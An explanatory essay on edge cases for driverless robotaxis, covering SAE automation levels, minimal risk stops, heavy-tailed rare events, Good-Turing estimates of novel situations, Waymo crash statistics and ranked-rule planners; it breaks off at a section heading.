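# Carjackers, Crowds, Animals and Costumes: Edge Cases for Rule-Based Driving in Autonomous Cars

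## How a driverless car decides what to do

In a driverless car, software does all of the driving and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Many of the driverless cars now on public roads are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. On 1 September 2026 it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and fewer elsewhere, down to some dozens in Denver. By October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars, and the company reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have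 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so much of the time nobody is inside to notice a problem.

Waymo's rival Zoox, which Amazon owns, is also moving into new markets. Tesla, another rival, opened a pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) identifies Baidu's Apollo service as Waymo's counterpart in China.

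At this volume, something that happens on one ride in a hundred thousand happens about every second day in California, so a fleet routinely meets events that a single driver rarely sees. An edge case is a rare situation that a driving system's designers did not provide for, or in which its usual rules give a bad answer. The long tail is the full range of these situations, which are individually rare but together happen often. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. This is a problem for the sensors, and Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles such problems fairly well. Situations that require reasoning about human behaviour are harder. Waymo's cars have also had trouble around school buses, but school buses are too common to count as an edge case.

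### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and a person steps into the road 30 metres ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which a chain of separate modules responds.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and another module compares the readings with a stored map to work out where the car is. Detection software then groups pixels and laser returns into objects, such as something upright moving away from the kerb. Classification software labels that object "pedestrian", usually with a confidence score. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds, which could be halfway across the road or back on the pavement. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed by comparing options such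 as braking hard, braking gently or steering round the pedestrian. Control software turns that choice into brake pressure and steering angle.

A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres and stops seven metres short of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres and hits the person. The planner therefore has to choose a suitable speed before anyone steps out. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) works through this problem for a pedestrian crossing. The system has to estimate its own braking capability and the road surface, allow for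 noise in the measured positions of everything around it, and use these to set the distance and speed at which it comes to a complete stop instead of driving through.

### Where rules enter, and where trained models do

The early stages of this chain mostly use trained models. Nobody can write pixel rules for what a pedestrian looks like in the rain, behind a parked van or pushing a pram, so engineers train neural networks on labelled examples instead. Prediction also now relies heavily on models trained on recorded traffic.

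Most written rules are in the planner. Some restate traffic law, such as waiting at a red light or giving way at a crossing. Under California's updated regulations, police can cite the company for a moving violation even when the car has no human driver, as ABC7 News reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Other rules come from the engineers, such as a minimum clearance when passing a cyclist, or an instruction to stop if a person is within a set distance of the car's path. A planner may treat a rule as hard and discard every path that breaks it, or treat it as soft and add a penalty to the path's score. When two rules conflict, the planner can use a ranking of the rules, called a rule hierarchy, to decide which one to follow.

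A rule-based planner chooses what to do using conditions and priorities that engineers wrote, while a learned planner uses a model trained on driving data. Current robotaxis combine written rules and trained models in proportions that differ by company. Tesla relies mostly on learned planning. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network that runs from camera images to steering and braking, and Tesla's robotaxis use the same approach. These robotaxis still follow a written rule about where they can drive, because people set the boundary of the service area.

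Each module in the modular chain passes a conclusion to the next and drops most of the evidence, a weakness that affects every edge case. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of information among the design's basic limits, along with its reliance on predefined rules. A planner that receives "pedestrian, 30 metres, walking pace" cannot take account of a police uniform or a raised fist unless an engineer designed the message to include it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recognised the problem early, arguing in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* that a car ought to establish whether a person who signals to it does so "with authority, with politeness, or with malice".

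Yu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the street. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it. A rule about people near the car would not apply yet, because no person has appeared. They conclude that weak reasoning now limits driverless cars more than weak sensing does, though they grant that perception is also unsolved.

### Levels, domains and the minimal risk condition

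Much of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the software drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the software also handles the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or conditions move outside the design limits, so anyone inside is just a passenger.

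Level 4 automation works only within an operational design domain, which SAE defines as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These include environment, geography, time of day, and road and traffic characteristics. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A Level 5 car has no such restriction and could drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human reasonably could.

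Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it performs, so a robotaxi that gets stuck in a crowd is still Level 4. The crowd doesn't necessarily take the car outside its domain either. An operator can keep its cars out of snow or off motorways, but it has little control over who is in the street.

When a Level 4 car cannot go on, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to "reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The car may first leave the traffic lane, or even return to its depot, but stopping in its current path can also qualify. The definition covers only the risk of a crash, not the risk of being robbed or of blocking an ambulance.

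In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News (2026) reported, and these use a slightly different term, a "mitigated" risk condition. Two months earlier SAE had pointed out a gap in the draft, in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach such a condition but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the draft did not define an unsafe place.

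A car that waits for a pedestrian is driving normally, not in a minimal risk condition, and will move off when the way is clear. The ordinary rule about people therefore means that a person who refuses to move can hold the car in place without any fault in the car or any fallback.

### Why the usual answer is to stop

A Level 3 car can pass a problem to its driver, but a Level 4 car can only turn to remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer the car's queries or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Stopping is the easiest manoeuvre to guarantee when parts have failed. Engineers can build brakes that apply by default, as the 2018 architecture paper proposes, whereas pulling over requires working steering and a view of the roadside. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard for these manoeuvres, so begins with the two simplest, a straight stop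 and a stop within the lane. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, had already accepted in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) that stopping in the car's path may be the only option.

Let p be the probability that the object ahead is a person, H the harm of hitting a person, and S the harm of a needless stop. Braking has the lower expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)S, or when p exceeds S/(S + H). To use invented figures, if S is 1 and H is 10,000, the car should brake when p is above about one in ten thousand. It will then brake for many false alarms, which is acceptable as long as S really is small. If S rises to 5,000 because stopping leaves a passenger within reach of an assailant, the threshold rises to one in three. If there is plainly a person in front of the car, the decision depends on weighing the harm of hitting that person against the harm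 of stopping, which a rule to stop when in doubt does not do.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that using a stop as the fallback assumes less motion means less risk. They accept that this works for a mechanical failure or for sensors degraded by bad weather, but it also assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as designed, but in places where they partly obstructed traffic. After a fatal shooting in the same city in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the roadway in front of an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. Tandon and colleagues gathered these incidents from news reports and public records of failures, with no count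 of the stops that went well, so they show that stopping can do harm but not how often it does.

Whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as "minimal risk" is disputed. A legal critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a particular system can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both. If a collision with a deer destroys key sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the software can do, but the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. Without this distinction, the critique argues, the definition of Level 4 is circular, because any system that manages any kind of stop has reached the minimal risk condition it was able to reach.

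Kröger and Brettin also say that a minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time, which may not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) is stricter and does not count a manoeuvre as a "minimal risk maneuver" if the vehicle carries it out without analysing its surroundings.

Kröger and Brettin compiled nearly 30 reasons for which designers expect a privately owned automated car to stop, among them flash ice, cyber attacks and violence by the occupants. Their list has no entry for a hostile person outside the car, who would have to go under a catch-all such as "foreseeable but unconsidered hazards". The conditions for setting off again also suit such a person badly. European Union rules let a car leave its minimal risk condition only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. That works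 for a bank of fog, but an assailant may stay because the car is waiting.

Four cases test the assumption that a car is safe once it stops. If an attacker stands in front of a robotaxi to hold it in place, stopping does what the attacker wants and may not make the passenger any safer. If a crowd surrounds the car, the software has to judge how long it can safely wait and how it could leave with people on every side, perhaps only a few of whom mean harm. If a cat crawls underneath, the danger begins when the car moves off, so the software needs to tell whether the space below is empty. If a person walks by dressed as a dinosaur, the software may not recognize them as a person, and a rule that protects people might not make the car stop.

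## How rare these situations are and why they cannot all be listed

The case against a complete driving rulebook is that there are unlimited kinds of road situations, and each kind needs its own response. Engineers can write only a finite number of responses, so any rulebook they write must fail somewhere.

Whether there are infinitely many kinds of edge case depends on how someone sorts them. Suppose a scene has ten features, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of the nearest pedestrian, and each feature can take ten values. That gives ten billion combinations, which is finite but far too many for engineers to write rules for one by one. Philip Koopman is a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he calls the number of edge cases infinite for practical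 purposes, partly because ordinary things keep combining in new ways. His examples include foot races that close roads, Halloween, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term.

Sorting scenes more coarsely gives a manageable number of categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to group three-second scenes from German motorways, and produced catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories. Sorting scenes only by what the car should do would be coarser still and give a short list, because a car can do little except steer and change speed.

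The argument holds only if there are more kinds of scene than engineers can handle and each kind calls for a different response. If people sort scenes finely, there are plenty of kinds, but many of them share a response. If people then merge the kinds that share a response, each remaining kind has its own, but there may be few enough to write down.

### The woman, the broom and the duck

Near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, a test car from the company's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. The encounter is the best-known test of whether a strange scene needs its own rule.

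*For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) reported that the car, "apparently perplexed", had "stopped and refused to go farther". John Krafcik, by then the project's chief executive, gave a more flattering account at an industry congress in Detroit in 2016. According to WardsAuto, he said that nobody had written code for such a scene, but "the car knew what to do". It waited for the way to clear and then went on by itself.

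Both accounts could be true. While the woman was going round in figures of eight, a car waiting for her would have looked the same as one that had shut down. The accounts differ mainly over how the incident ended. Johnson wrote that researchers had to take the wheel when the cars could not handle a situation and shut down, but did not say whether anyone did so in this case. Krafcik said the car needed no help, though he was also promoting the project.

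Government Technology's *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for ‘Weird Situations’ on Surface Streets* quotes Chris Urmson, who directed the project in 2015, as saying that he would never have thought of the scenario, however long he had, and that the state's driving handbook did not cover it. Much like Krafcik, he said the car only had to recognise that something weird was going on and let it play out.

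On any of these accounts, the car managed without a rule about ducks. Waymo's *Chris Urmson* (2015), a blog post from the Google years, lists the general principles the cars followed instead. If the software could not confidently identify something or predict its behavior, the car slowed down to gather more information. The software sorted moving objects into vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians to predict their movements, and when in doubt the car stopped. A few principles like these cover any number of scenes, just as a rule against driving into occupied space covers ducks, sofas and objects nobody has thought of. The car therefore does not need a separate response for each kind of situation, so the argument fails as it stands.

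A default such as waiting always gives the car something to do in a situation nobody listed, but it may be the wrong thing. Government Technology pointed out that human drivers might have watched the woman and the duck and driven on when they saw a safe opening, whereas the Google car would wait until its sensors found nothing in the way. That delay matters little on a quiet street, but it would matter far more if an ambulance were behind the car.

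General rules also fail when two scenes look alike but need different responses. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the main difference between these scenes is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A rule that considers only "person" and "stop sign" treats both scenes the same way and gets one of them wrong.

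A rulebook assigns an action to each combination of the features it uses. It fails when two situations match on all of those features but call for different actions. Engineers can fix any such pair by adding a feature, such as whether the pole touches the ground, but they cannot know that they have found the last pair. The same limit applies to a model trained on finite data and to a human driver. This does not prove that every rulebook will fail badly, because the remaining pairs could be harmless or extremely rare. The practical importance of the limit depends on how often cars meet situations that their existing responses handle badly, which in turn depends on how rare events are distributed.

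### Heavy tails

Suppose someone ranks every kind of road surprise from the most common to the least. If each kind is half as common as the one before, the top 20 account for all but about one surprise in a million, and engineers could deal with them one at a time. Now suppose instead that there are a million kinds and that the frequency of each is proportional to one divided by its rank. The top thousand then account for only about half of all surprises. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed, and road surprises may follow one.

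Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, calculated how the benefit of road testing depends on the number of kinds of unsafe surprise. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produce about a thousand surprises. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, testers see only about 1% of them. Fixing every kind they see raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

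In March 2026 Waymo reported that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet facing 100,000 equally rare kinds of situation would need more than 300 years to halve its rate of surprises, even if every fix worked the first time.

Koopman also compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the American Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so someone who tried to learn the lottery's payouts from even a million tickets would probably miss the jackpot, the outcome that matters most.

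Koopman's mileage figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured how many kinds of rare situations exist. In 2018 he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position, is also cautious. It argues only that a heavy tail could prevent companies from making their cars acceptably safe by test-driving them and fixing the failures they find.

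By 2026 Koopman was more definite and thought the industry would probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. One reason is that the world keeps changing. Another is that retraining may not work. For example, a school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman counts this as an edge case because he uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data. He also grants that a company only has to catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk.

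### How likely the next surprise is to be new

An operator cannot count the kinds of odd event it has never seen, but it can use its log to estimate the chance that the next odd event will be of an unseen kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is N1/N, where N is the number of odd events in the log and N1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War.

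To see why, we can remove one event from the log and check whether any remaining event is of the same kind. There is no match if the removed event was the only example of its kind, which is true of N1 of the N events. So a share N1/N of the logged events are unlike all the others, and the next event has roughly the same chance of being new.

This follows from the algebra. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N1 is N·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1) summed over all kinds. Dividing by N gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is exactly the expected chance that the event after the first N − 1 is of an unseen kind. In a long log, the difference between N − 1 and N events has no practical effect.

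Suppose an operator has logged 10,000 odd events, and 3,000 kinds appear only once. The next odd event then has about a 30% chance (3,000/10,000) of being a new kind. This is a share of odd events, not of trips. The operator can calculate it without guessing how many kinds exist.

The estimate also differs between Koopman's two cases, even though each produces about a thousand surprises in a billion miles. It is close to zero with 100 kinds of surprise, because almost no kind appears exactly once, and about 99% with 100,000 kinds, because about 990 of the thousand surprises are the only one of their kind.

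The method assumes that events are independent and that their probabilities stay the same, so a log from Phoenix in summer is of little use for predicting events in Denver in winter. The result also depends on how finely the operator sorts events. The duck is one of many entries if it is filed with dogs and deer under "animal in the road", but it will probably remain the only entry if the category is "duck pursued by a wheelchair user with a broom".

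Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted about 1,500 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities. They then split these into 44 groups by the tilt of a chest sensor, and split those into 78 by the intensity of movement. With each split, a larger share of the same recordings fell into groups with few examples.

In another motion dataset, sorted even more finely, about 95% of the data fell into groups with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same percentage in records of 275 hospital admissions and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning systems. The percentages may match more because of how they chose the groups, since the share reaches 100% in any dataset if every example gets its own group. An estimate of 30% new kinds is therefore useful only if the grouping is sensible. For driving,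 that means grouping two events together when the same response suits both.

An operator can also estimate how much data it needs to be fairly sure of seeing every kind of situation above a certain frequency. If a kind of situation turns up in one scene in 100,000, the chance of missing it in n scenes is about e^(−n/100,000), which falls to 5% at around 300,000 scenes. In simulations, Roßberg and colleagues needed between 296,000 and 302,000 scenes to be 95% sure of seeing every category in their catalogue plus one new category of that frequency.

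If a thousand such categories were missing instead of one, the operator would need about a million scenes. The motorway data recorded only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so collecting more of it would not have revealed a pedestrian or a duck.

An unfamiliar event is not necessarily dangerous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) says that nobody can anticipate every rare case, but that some are easy even for a system that never encountered them during development. The duck seems to have been one of these easy cases.

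A formula from Pal and colleagues combines the two points. If B is the share of events that belong to poorly covered kinds, overall accuracy is (1 − B) times the accuracy on well-covered kinds, plus B times the accuracy on poorly covered ones. Suppose B is 30%, and the car responds well to 99% of events of well-covered kinds and 90% of the rest. It then responds well to 96.3% of all odd events, and most of its failures come from the poorly covered kinds. Improving the general responses to raise that 90% may help more than adding entries to the list.

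### Whether driving needs general intelligence

Some people suspect that a Level 5 car would need human-level general intelligence to respond well enough to the full range of situations on the road. They accept that existing software can plan a route, keep to a lane, avoid obstacles and work in a restricted area. On unrestricted roads, they argue, a car would also have to predict how people will react to it and to one another, including people who deliberately obstruct or deceive it, and deal with sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges. They expect a machine that only follows rules to do worse than a person in these situations.

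Koopman has an anecdote that supports them. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with room to drive between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down. He then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, and worked out that it was straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven on, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road.

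One reply is that people do not handle many of these situations well either. If someone stands in front of a car to delay it, a human driver has no obviously good option. A fair assessment would compare autonomous cars with actual human drivers.

Another reply is that human drivers follow unwritten rules that differ from the law, and that engineers could build those into a car without giving it general intelligence. In Karachi, by one account, drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road move off if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because they fear a robbery. Engineers could write a rule for that custom once they had heard of it, but they still could not list the customs that nobody had told them about.

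A third reply, that a car needs little of general intelligence because it makes only the sort of decisions that people make in a few seconds, is only partly right. The short time rules out long chains of reasoning, but it does not limit how much a driver needs to know. Koopman had only moments to think about the dog, and he used knowledge that has little to do with driving, about how dogs stand and what leashes do.

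The argument is about Level 5. A Level 4 car can avoid roads prone to landslides and can call on remote assistance. Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's admission that it cannot train its cars for every edge case. Waymo's service does not refute the argument, because its cars can request human help, but it shows that a company can run a large service without putting human intelligence in the car.

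### Rare cases and the overall safety record

Someone could also accept that every rulebook has gaps but argue that they matter little because the cars drive so safely overall. In September 2026 Waymo published crash figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
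|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo calculates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The company argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that human drivers face.

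The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts every crash regardless of fault. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported nationally. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

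The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little, and snow, which these cities rarely get. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one.

The average human driver is also a low standard in some respects, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparisons with this average mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that partly answers this criticism. In it, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models.

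The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS warned that current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

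These results are strong evidence that odd situations do not cause enough injuries to outweigh the benefits of driverless cars. Waymo's crash total already includes crashes caused by edge cases, and it is still low.

However, many of the harms in edge cases involve no crash. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if there was contact with the Waymo vehicle, so a robotaxi that stops in the road and traps a frightened passenger or blocks an ambulance doesn't change the crash rate unless another vehicle hits it. Infobae reports a similar complaint from Koopman, who thinks overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

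Koopman and Widen argue that a good average safety record is only one of several conditions for acceptable safety. For example, a company should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and its software should not drive in ways that would be considered negligent if a person did the same. A fleet could reduce total injuries and still fail either of these conditions.

Past figures are also a poor guide to deliberate interference, because people, unlike ducks, learn that a car will wait for them and can tell others. Suppose each successful attempt to interfere with a robotaxi inspires r more on average. If r is 0.5, one attempt leads to two in total, including the original. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten. If r is 1 or more, the attempts continue until the company, the police or the public changes something. Good-Turing estimates do not work here either, because the events are not independent.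 A fleet that shares software is especially exposed, since a trick that works on one car will probably work on thousands.

Google saw a mild version of this in 2014. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that wrote software fixes, told Johnson that if a car always yields, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". Google made its cars more assertive, so that they left shorter gaps on freeways than some driving manuals recommend and edged forward at four-way stops when it was their turn. Fairfield was giving his impression from test drives, and he was talking about pushy motorists, who give way when the other car holds its ground. Engineers cannot use the same remedy against someone on foot who blocks a robotaxi to attack its passenger, because that would mean threatening to run the person over.

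## Ranking rules so that some may be broken

If engineers program "never cross a solid line" as a hard rule and a fallen tree blocks the lane, the planner discards every path round the tree and the car stays where it is. Human drivers treat some rules as more important than others. They cross the line to get round the tree, but not while a cyclist is coming the other way. Engineers can give the planner this ranking, so that it only has to compare how badly each path breaks each rule. Nobody can list every situation in advance, and ranking the rules is the best way for a rule-based approach to deal with that.

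### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form. The paper came from nuTonomy, a driverless car company then part of the car parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in the system is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the car's path and the movements of everyone else in the scene.

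How engineers score a violation affects what the car does after it breaks a rule. A rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h could score 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, but then a car that has to speed for a moment cannot improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. Because they rule out no outcome in advance, the planner can still pick the least bad one when every outcome is terrible, whereas a planner with only hard rules would have no permitted path.

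A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If every rule is ranked above or below every other, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down to the next only if there is a tie, as in alphabetical order. The order can also be partial, which means that engineers leave some pairs of rules unranked and accept either result.

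Censi and colleagues tested different rankings on the planner of a Renault Zoe research car. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. The researchers then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault a higher priority than avoiding those someone else caused. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than when it had swerved. Passengers therefore have good reason to prefer the first ranking, though a company's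 lawyers might prefer the second.

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook keeps every strict preference it already had when engineers rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a new rule at the bottom. A company could therefore start from a common international rulebook and add local rules for each country. Adding a rule anywhere but the bottom may reverse earlier decisions. This is awkward for edge cases, because the missing rule that an incident exposes often belongs near the top.

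In 2019 nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. Ranking 200 rules completely means deciding the order of 19,900 pairs, so they proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups. They also thought that national regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

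Motional, a joint venture of Aptiv and Hyundai, took over nuTonomy's work. By 2026 it was rebuilding its driving software around large learned models. Such a system can still use ranked rules, for example to check the paths that a learned planner generates.

### A lorry beside a solid line

Suppose a lorry has broken down in a two-lane street with a solid centre line, and the recovery truck is 40 minutes away. The oncoming lane is clear and the pavement is empty. A driverless car behind the lorry can wait, cross the line or mount the kerb. The table uses invented figures to show how each option scores against four ranked rules.

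| Rule, highest first | Wait | Cross the line | Mount the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep a safe distance from people (number of people too close) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Stay off the pavement (metres driven on it) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3. Do not stay blocked (1 if blocked) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Do not cross a solid line (metres driven over it) | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Place in the ranking | Second | First | Third |

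All three options satisfy the first rule. Mounting the kerb breaks the second and waiting breaks the third, so the car crosses the line. Crossing breaks only the fourth rule, which does not affect the choice because the second and third have already eliminated the other options.

If a cyclist then approaches in the other lane, crossing scores 1 on the first rule and drops to last place. The car waits until the cyclist has gone by and then crosses, without needing a specific rule about cyclists and broken-down lorries.

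But the answer depends on the order of the rules. If engineers swap the third and fourth rules, the car sits behind the lorry for 40 minutes. If they leave those two rules unranked, the rulebook rejects the kerb but does not choose between waiting and crossing. Censi and colleagues found something similar when their planner had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave plenty of room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, and passed closely within the lane when the order was reversed. The table also has no row for danger to the passenger, such as an attacker at the window, and anyone who adds one must decide which existing rules it should override.

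### The smallest risk at the top

The first row of the table scores safety as yes or no, but a car's software works with probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10 million chance that someone will be hurt if the car waits, because another driver could hit it from behind, and a 2 in 10 million chance if the car crosses. If the first rule is scored by risk, the two options no longer tie, and the car would wait even if the recovery truck were four hours away.

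Under a strict ranking, the lower rules hardly ever matter, because two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, and even a tiny difference under the top rule outweighs how badly the car breaks the rules below it. The car can also look reckless. For example, it would drive along the pavement if that route had the lowest estimated risk by one in a billion.

Censi and colleagues' definition does not settle this, because a rule in their system scores one outcome at a time, not a range of possible outcomes. Engineers could score only the outcome they consider most likely, which treats small risks as zero. Or they could average the scores of all possible outcomes, but then the ties disappear.

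One solution is to have the planner count any risk below a threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. Waiting and crossing then tie on safety, and the car crosses the line. But someone has to choose that threshold. A fleet that made a thousand such manoeuvres a day, each just under one in a million, would hurt someone about once every three years. The planner would also ignore differences in risk below the threshold, so it would choose a manoeuvre with nine times the risk to save a few seconds.

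The other solution is to weight risk and delay and add them up. Suppose engineers count one injury as equal to W minutes of delay. Crossing adds a 1 in 10 million risk of injury and saves 40 minutes, so it is worthwhile if W/10,000,000 is less than 40, or if W is below 400 million minutes (about 760 years). If W is 100 million, the added risk counts as much as 10 minutes of delay, so the car crosses to save 40 minutes but waits if the lorry will be gone in five. That seems sensible, but it requires an engineer to write down that one injury is equal to about 190 years of delay.

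Rulebooks allow weights between rules of equal rank, so ranking and weighting can be combined. A company might weigh delay against comfort while keeping safety strictly above both. But delay sometimes affects safety too. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, a 40-minute wait could kill someone. The planner can count that risk under the safety rule only if it recognises the ambulance and can estimate the effect of the delay.

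Drivers make these trade-offs constantly, and so do governments when they set speed limits. Drivers never have to put a number on them, but a planner with weights or thresholds contains such a number whether or not its engineers thought about it. I would be uncomfortable defending any particular number in court after an injury, which may be why companies prefer strict rankings.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

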